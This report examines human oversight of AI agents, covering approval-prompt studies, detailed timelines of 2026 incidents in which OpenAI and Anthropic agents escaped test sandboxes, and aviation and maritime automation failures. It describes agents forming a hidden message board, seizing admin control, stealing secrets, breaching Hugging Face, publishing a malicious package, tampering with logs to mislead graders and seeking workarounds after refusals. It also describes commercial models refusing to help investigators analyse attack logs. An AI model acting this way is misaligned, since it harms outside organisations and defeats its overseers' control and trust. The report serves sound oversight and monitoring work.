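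Pausing before irreversible actions might cause few interruptions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible. Claude made these estimates from individual calls, without the rest of the run as context.

Judging one action at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the file's contents came from. A rule for such cases has to account for where the data came from as well as the action.

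### The case for and against approval prompts

An approval prompt guarantees that the agent waits, and it spares the overseer from having to notice the right moment. It can also work fairly well if it contains the right information. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions, each with 20 participants who judged 12 requests. The pooled answers give the following results, with d′ again measuring how well people told unsafe requests from safe ones:

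| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

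Participants got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not only more suspicious, since d′ rose along with the rejections. Spelling out the effect may not have helped, because a difference of that size could be due to chance. Even with the best version, participants approved 24% of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the plain prompt. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes.

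The strongest evidence against permission prompts is how people respond to large numbers of them. According to the August article by Anthropic, users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that many people approve prompts without checking them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

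Anthropic used its own test to justify a product decision, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The company also says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People therefore seem more willing to think about one decision that shapes the whole job than about dozens of small ones, though many of the rejections may just be requests for improvements.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one that showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

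*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. It recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

Fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

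| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model screened actions and referred some to the participant | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant set four general rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so 70% of its prompts concerned a real problem. Participants still approved nearly half of these actions. An accurate alert is therefore not enough if the person does not see the action as a problem. Some participants may have noticed that the agent went beyond its task but liked the result, since 88% of those who approved every action let it phone the airport to confirm a flight.

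General rules did worst because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control does not show how well a prompt protects them.

A classifier can take over routine decisions, but it misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents tend to look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal, so an overseer who rejects an action should also check what the agent tries next.

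## How long did it take to notice in real incidents?

After a real incident, investigators have to work out from logs when the problem began, often weeks later, whereas a researcher who plants a problem in an experiment already knows. Two incidents from 2026 have detailed public timelines, and both arose during tests of how well models can hack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

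The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each row covers a separate step because people noticed some steps much sooner than others.

| What happened | When it began | First noticed | Who noticed | Signal | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
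| OpenAI agents exchanged messages through an internal service | 12 May | Around 26 May | An OpenAI team | The messages, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | By 6 August |
| OpenAI agents took administrator control of that service | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert after the service crashed | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Between 13 and 16 July | Hugging Face | Automated triage of security records | 16 July |
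| OpenAI agents regained control of the service, then of a research cluster | 13 July | 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert about unusual account activity | By 26 August |
| Two Claude models entered two organisations' systems | Not published for each case (the earliest incidents date from April) | 24 July | Anthropic | A search of stored runs | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Not published | About an hour later | The package registry's security software | An automatic check | 30 July |

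The detection delay depends on which step counts as the start. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July. That was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, 55 days after agents first gained unauthorised internet access, and 69 days after the first message.

### The early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, each on an isolated virtual computer. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note on a shared internal service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board. About two weeks later, around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that early signs like these should have led to a faster response.

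On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. They also found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The responders had identified the activity correctly but underestimated how much it mattered. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about hacking may have looked routine. The agents had also taken administrator control of the service the evening before, and nobody recognised this until 5 July.

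Responders discovered the takeover after the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led them to an unauthorised account. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in July were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. A more sensitive monitor would not have fixed the failure to act.

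### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face found them with a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. The connection between several signals revealed the break-in.

Hugging Face did not say exactly when it detected the intrusion, but its notice of Thursday 16 July places the detection "earlier this week". That suggests Monday at the earliest, about two days after the agents got in. The weekend may have added to the delay. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

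Two days is a long delay when agents act this quickly. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions from the four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. Many failed attempts can help a defender because each one may leave a record, but they also add to the material the defender must search to find the few that succeeded.

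Hugging Face used language models for this search too, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they blocked many of the requests because the logs were full of attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. An overseer who plans to investigate with a language model should therefore test it on realistic attack logs beforehand.

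When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Agents regained administrator control of OpenAI's internal service on 13 July, and OpenAI's next alert came six days later, on Sunday 19 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

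| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop them. The detection delay doesn't include any time lost between recognising a problem and acting on it, so an organisation should measure both.

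On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and the same outside account. The companies recognised the connection only by comparing their evidence.

OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's own alert started the investigation that turned up the credentials, which would probably have led it to Hugging Face even without the disclosure.

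Stopping the models took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind most of the attack had ended. They later found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Anthropic's search of old runs

Anthropic learned of its incidents by searching its records. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, it checked whether its own agents had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unrecognised for roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

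The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first.

The three incidents left different signs in the traces:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In each run, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and the attack continued.
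- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.
- In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

The package's removal from PyPI was the fastest detection of any step in the table, but Anthropic did not learn from it that an agent had published the package. The internal model's decision to stop did not alert anyone either. A run that ends because the agent discovered it was attacking a real company should be among the first that a person reads, but the closing record might show only a normal end.

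Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face did notice, but it faced thousands of actions over several days and had an automated system searching for attacks. Anthropic describes the techniques in its own incidents as basic, and a small organisation may have no one watching for them. Companies that run agents therefore cannot rely on affected organisations to report a problem.

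The six runs were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, so even a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced mostly false alerts. Anthropic could narrow the search because it was checking specifically whether an agent had reached the internet. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Evidence that already existed

In all these incidents, the evidence existed before anyone looked for it. Anthropic had stored the transcripts, and OpenAI had the agents' messages and written reasoning, in which the agents often openly described departing from their task. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Other agents described the activity as unethical and refused to join.

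OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors that could have read this reasoning. These are models that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, and they already covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents and many training runs. They were not running on the tests that led to the break-in, so improving the monitors would not have helped unless OpenAI had also run them on those tests.

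Written reasoning is not always this open, and some of these agents also tried to mislead the software that scored them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

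OpenAI could have used the type of task to decide where to look. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents also used the board more when they were allowed to reason more.

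A team that can read only a few runs could start with long attempts at tasks that no agent has solved. This would have worked well for ExploitGym but not for Anthropic's incidents, where the main cause was a connection that should not have existed.

### From detection to disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had harmed outsiders within a week of understanding it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and the public on 21 July. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents and published its report three days after that.

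The earlier warnings took longer to become public. Fortune reported on the agents' messages on 6 August, more than two months after an OpenAI team saw them. The technical report of 26 August includes the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Until then, a reader of the July announcements could have thought that OpenAI's first sign of trouble came on 19 July.

In the Australian Medicare portal case, OpenAI agents accessed the portal on 18 June, OpenAI was aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Recognition therefore took about six to eleven weeks, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the government knew. Until then, the government could not investigate for itself or check whether anyone else had been affected.

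Disclosure by one company can also help others notice incidents sooner. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review within two days, and Anthropic found incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Anthropic has encouraged other AI companies to search their records in the same way.

### How monitoring changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which an agent uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For its Astra-class models, which may have critical cyber capabilities, the rule also covers all other tool use.

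The company also changed what happens after an alert. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false.

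If staff had applied this rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. That assumes they would have classed unusual account activity as severe, which isn't certain. OpenAI is writing clearer criteria for severity and specifying who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt all tests of one type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

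OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it tested them on an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar problem. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

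The new rule will interrupt good work whenever responders can't identify a false alarm in time. If this happens often, staff may start dismissing alerts faster to keep their experiments running.

Anthropic's plans are less specific. In July it promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its investigation tools, and check its outside suppliers more rigorously. Directly checking whether a test machine could reach the internet would have caught the original fault before any agent started work.

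### Incidents missing from the record

Published incidents give a poor estimate of how quickly people usually notice. The table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, and companies have little reason to publish one that a person stopped after two minutes.

Recent incidents with long delays are also missing because nobody has noticed them yet. Suppose ten incidents began each month from January to September, and people noticed half of them within the same month and the other half after eight months. By the end of September, they would know about all 45 quick cases but only five slow ones, those that began in January. Quickly noticed incidents would seem to make up 90% of the total, when the true share is 50%.

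How the companies searched also affects what they found. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, so the review would not have found an agent that misused files inside a customer's network. OpenAI limited the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation to 7–13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

These tests were also unusual because the companies had asked the agents to hack and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the instructions and harness from its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. Ordinary agents may therefore cause fewer incidents of this kind. But both companies had kept detailed records and had staff who could search them, and many organisations that use agents have neither.

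According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log them systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Such a log would need to record when each incident began and when someone recognised it, and include the incidents that staff caught at once, to allow a fair estimate of detection delays.

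## How does watching an AI agent differ from supervising conventional automation?

Independent investigators in aviation and shipping have long established when a problem began and when someone noticed it, and their reports show that people also miss changes in systems much simpler than an AI agent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two accidents in which an automatic system stopped doing something its operators relied on. Both times, the equipment signalled the change, but the operators carried on as before.

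### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light showing that its nose wheel was locked into place did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot while they dealt with the light. They then flew into the ground without noticing that the plane was descending, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

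The autopilot had an altitude hold function, which a pilot could switch off by pressing on the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was in use. The autopilot stayed on but then kept only the aircraft's angle steady, so the aircraft could climb or sink. No warning sounded, and normally the only signs were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels.

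| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 288 | Altitude hold disengages, perhaps because the captain leans on the control wheel while turning to speak |
| 160 | Engine power begins to fall and the aircraft starts its final descent |
| 94 | A half-second chord signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude |
| 32 | An air traffic controller sees an altitude of 900 feet and asks how things are going |
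| 7 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

Nobody in the cockpit commented on the chord. The light had failed because both its bulbs had burned out, and the captain and first officer were occupied with its jammed fitting. The second officer had gone below to look at the wheel. The altimeters showed the descent, but the captain had not assigned anyone to watch them. Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more died later.

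The NTSB believes one or both pilots deliberately reduced power to correct the speed. This would have been safe with altitude hold on. If they thought altitude hold was still on, they made a mode error. They also had little experience with the remaining mode, because the airline did not allow crews to use it.

The radar system sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for up to three scans, so the controller had reason to doubt the signal on his screen and asked the crew a general question instead of warning them. Their reply that they wanted to turn back to the airport reassured him.

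### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near Nantucket Island. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the ship had 1,509 people on board and was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

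The ship's autopilot steered by GPS. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, according to an NTSB letter on the accident. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. It did not correct for the wind and sea pushing the ship west, so the error grew for more than 33 hours.

The receiver had four ways to signal the switch:

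| Signal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps | It ended after one second |
| "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen | The officers knew these symbols but testified that they had not seen them |
| A marker for invalid data, sent to the autopilot | The autopilot's software did not check for it |
| An electronic switch for an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm |

The autopilot also checked the GPS position against its own, which it calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions depended on the ship's speed and heading. They drifted away from the true position together, so the alarm did not sound.

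The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land and provided an independent check on the GPS. It showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The officers had treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. One testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then.

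The officers also interpreted other evidence to fit the GPS. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected a buoy and accepted it as that buoy, although glare kept him from confirming it by eye. He did not mention this doubt when he handed over to the second officer. Because the GPS showed the ship on course, the second officer later told the captain that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. A depth alarm could have warned them, but someone had left it set to zero instead of the usual three metres.

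A printed log on the bridge contained further evidence. It took its course readings from the GPS unit, and for most of the voyage it recorded headings of 197° and 0° while the ship steered about 336°. The cruise line told the NTSB that the unit's dead-reckoning mode had caused these readings.

STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had warned in its manual that the navigator could lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

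### What the cockpit mode display shows

Modern airliners show the active modes on a strip called the flight mode annunciator, usually at the top of the main screen in front of each pilot. It typically has separate labels for engine thrust, direction, and climb or descent. On many Boeing aircraft, a box appears around a new label for ten seconds. A modern flight control system typically has more than 20 modes for pilots to learn.

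Pilots select modes on one panel, which shows what they asked for, while a separate strip shows what the aircraft is doing. Mumaw (2000) warns in *What's it doing now?* that this separation can lead to poor monitoring, and that some modes change without any action by the pilot. An agent's trace similarly records both the model requested and the model that answered.

A label is useful only to someone who knows what it implies. For example, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, has a mode called HOLD in which it does not manage the aircraft's speed, though a pilot could easily assume from the name that it does. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) calls for simpler and more intuitive mode displays because mode confusion still causes accidents.

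### Do pilots notice when the mode is wrong?

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this with 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers made the flight harder with late changes of runway and altitude, and at three points they put a false label on the mode display. Afterwards, they tested how well each pilot understood the modes.

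The results, published in 2007, show that the pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed automatically.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes an event in which researchers put a cruising aircraft into a mode in which it would not begin its planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure that the correct mode was active in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong label and did nothing, and many were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

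Those nine pilots might not have noticed the label, or they might have read it without understanding its effect. A brighter label could help with the first problem but not the second. The experiment may also have made the task harder than usual, because the second pilot was working with the experimenters. In normal service, the second pilot might have caught some of the errors.

Other eye-tracking studies suggest that pilots make limited use of the mode display. In 2006, Björklund and colleagues found that flight crews tracked the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the display. This is partly sensible, since the altimeter shows directly whether the aircraft is descending, but relying on the altimeter leaves less time to correct a wrong mode.

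Mumaw and Billman warn that eye movements are also poor evidence of attention. Pilots' minds wander during quiet periods, and people can miss something unexpected even when they are looking right at it. In some accidents, the ground-proximity system called out "terrain" for as long as ten seconds while the pilot kept pushing the nose down. Mumaw and Billman recommend judging awareness mainly by whether a person takes the right action. An organisation that oversees agents should likewise not assume that someone who opened a trace or clicked a notice understood it.

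### Drivers and silent failures

In a simulator study published in 2020, Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control fails without warning. The system normally slows a car when the vehicle ahead slows down. When it failed, drivers braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. One explanation is that drivers using the adaptive system expected the car to brake, so they were not alarmed at first when the vehicle ahead got closer.

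Callum Mole and colleagues made automated steering fail in another simulator study that year. Drivers responded more slowly when the failure was mild or when they also had a mental task to do. A mild failure leaves more time to respond but gives a weaker signal. Response times varied so much that the researchers' model predicted many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

Trent Victor and colleagues showed in 2018 that drivers can fail to act even when they are watching the road. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not brake. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it.

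The drivers' trust in the car had probably led them to expect it to brake. Someone watching an AI agent get close to editing a forbidden file could likewise assume that it will stop. A driver has a fairly clear idea of what counts as an obstacle, but the user has to remember which files the agent may edit.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. In an industrial plant, this usually means watching the process and taking over when something goes wrong.

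- People lose skills they do not practise. An operator who takes over from the automation may have been an expert once but be out of practice now.
- Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, which is impossible in a sudden emergency.
- People cannot watch for rare events indefinitely, so the plant needs automatic alarms. Someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working.
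- Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.
- If a computer makes decisions because it is faster or better than a person, that person cannot check each decision as it happens.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their operators get the least practice in dealing with failures.

People lose awareness when they monitor passively, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions with different amounts of computer help. When the help failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without it, and understood the situation less well. Intermediate levels of help, which left part of the decision to people, reduced the problem.

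This is a reason for an agent to consult the user on a few choices that shape the work, such as which of two repairs to make, instead of asking them to approve every small command.

### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it.

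1. The user has two jobs: to get the work done and to check how the agent does it.
2. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than the user can review them.
3. The user takes shortcuts, such as approving requests out of habit or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
4. Since the agent does the work, the user gets less practice in gathering evidence, questioning claims and doing the task itself.
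5. The user becomes worse at recognising errors and relies on the agent even more.

The paper also describes how careless approvals could teach a model to produce work that careless people approve, since developers often train models on human feedback.

The experiments on long traces and permission prompts support the first three steps. Evidence for the last two is weaker because the paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns chatbots, other kinds of automation or people's accounts of their own work. For example, it cites a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues as initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less brain connectivity. The study measured the brain activity of 54 participants while they wrote. Lower activity during an easier task does not show that someone has lost the ability to do the harder one.

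Research on developers describes how experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also documents the shortcuts developers use to work around the difficulties of oversight. But people whose skills are intact may still take shortcuts because they are short of time.

Medicine offers more direct evidence of lost skill. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not measure how well doctors checked the AI.

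Some findings on agents suggest the opposite. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than beginners, and the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. Neither finding shows what happens after months of use, but practice with feedback may improve oversight.

A direct test would measure how well programmers find planted errors, then measure it again after six months in which half use agents for most of their work and half write most of their code by hand. If the agent users became worse at telling faulty code from sound code, that would support the claim of lasting skill loss. Fatigue would be a better explanation if they only missed more errors at the end of a long day.

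Rotating overseers and giving them breaks would help with fatigue, while regular work without the agent would help preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds, along with deliberate pauses that make the user think. All these measures reduce the time an agent saves, so an organisation should measure whether they improve detection.

### Agents and conventional automation compared

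The table compares a coding or office agent with the automation on an airliner, ship or industrial plant.

| Feature | Conventional automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of modes | Sometimes more than 20, but a manual can list them all | A manual can list the permission modes but not every way the agent may approach a task |
| Repeatability | The same inputs and settings normally give the same response | The same task can go differently each time |
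| Speed | A fault may develop over seconds or hours | One step may take seconds, and many agents can act at once |
| Independent instruments | Altimeters, depth sounders and separate navigation systems | Records in the systems the agent acts on, if someone checks them |
| Physical cues | Movement, sound and the view outside | Usually none |
| Operator training | Licences and simulator checks for airline pilots, less consistent elsewhere | Usually no required training |
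| Certified alarms | Regulators require and approve some, such as ground-proximity warnings | No common set of tested alarms |
| Answers to questions | Displays show settings and measurements | The agent can explain itself, but the explanation may be false |

Agents are harder to supervise because they have no known normal range. An aircraft in level flight has one correct altitude, so engineers could set the L-1011's warning chord to sound when the plane strayed 250 feet from it. An agent that repairs auth.ts might reasonably edit one file or six. An alarm set to go off at three files would interrupt some good repairs and still miss a harmful edit to the first file.

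Agents are also easier to supervise in some ways. An overseer can often pause one without physical danger, while the crew of Flight 401 had to keep flying as they worked on the light. The overseer can then take an hour to read the trace, or run the task again in a saved copy of the files. A second run may take a different course, but several runs can show whether a problem recurs.

An AI agent's records can also be clearer than those of conventional automation. Investigators of the Miami crash had 62 kinds of flight data and a cockpit recording, but they could not establish which autopilot was on or exactly why it stopped holding altitude. A complete agent trace would show the tool call that changed a setting and what the model had read beforehand, though the model's reasons might remain uncertain.

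Conventional automation does not always have the safeguards in the table. The officers of the Royal Majesty had up to about a month of on-the-job training on the ship's navigation system and no formal course. The NTSB criticised the international standards for training crews and for designing and testing such systems. Many AI agents today are closer to that ship than to a modern airliner in the safeguards they have.

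### Which practices carry over to agents

Like pilots, people overseeing agents would benefit from a good mode display. It should show the active model and permissions beside the ones the user selected, and state what each mode does, such as "edits files without asking". A mode change should also produce a new signal. Flight 401's crew had to notice that a light had gone out, and a user is just as likely to overlook a missing badge. A fallback notice that scrolls out of view is similarly easy to miss.

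Alarm rules for conventional automation also apply to AI agents if the rules cover what happens after the alarm sounds. The half-second chord and the one-second chirps ended whether or not anyone had heard them. An important alert about an agent should stay active until a named person acknowledges it. Someone should also test the whole route from the agent to that person. A similar test would have revealed the unconnected alarm on the Royal Majesty. Minor changes should not trigger alerts that stay active until acknowledged.

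Cross-checks help only if they use independent evidence. The ship's autopilot compared two positions that depended on the same measurements, and a second model that reads only the first agent's report has the same weakness.

Teams can also adopt two practices that need no new software. The NTSB stresses that one pilot should monitor the aircraft at all times. When one agent causes trouble, one team member should likewise keep watching the agents that are still running. When a shift ends, the person leaving should tell their replacement which facts they checked and which they assumed. The Royal Majesty's chief officer, for example, could have said that he had seen a radar target but had not confirmed that it was the buoy.

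Other practices depend on the system staying the same. Pilots can study a fixed list of modes and rehearse known failures in a simulator. An agent's overseer can rehearse how to stop it or restore its files, but no course can cover everything it might do. A regulator could certify an alarm for one version of an agent, but a new model or instruction could change how well the alarm works. The team running the agent would have to test the alarm again after each change, including any the provider makes without notice.
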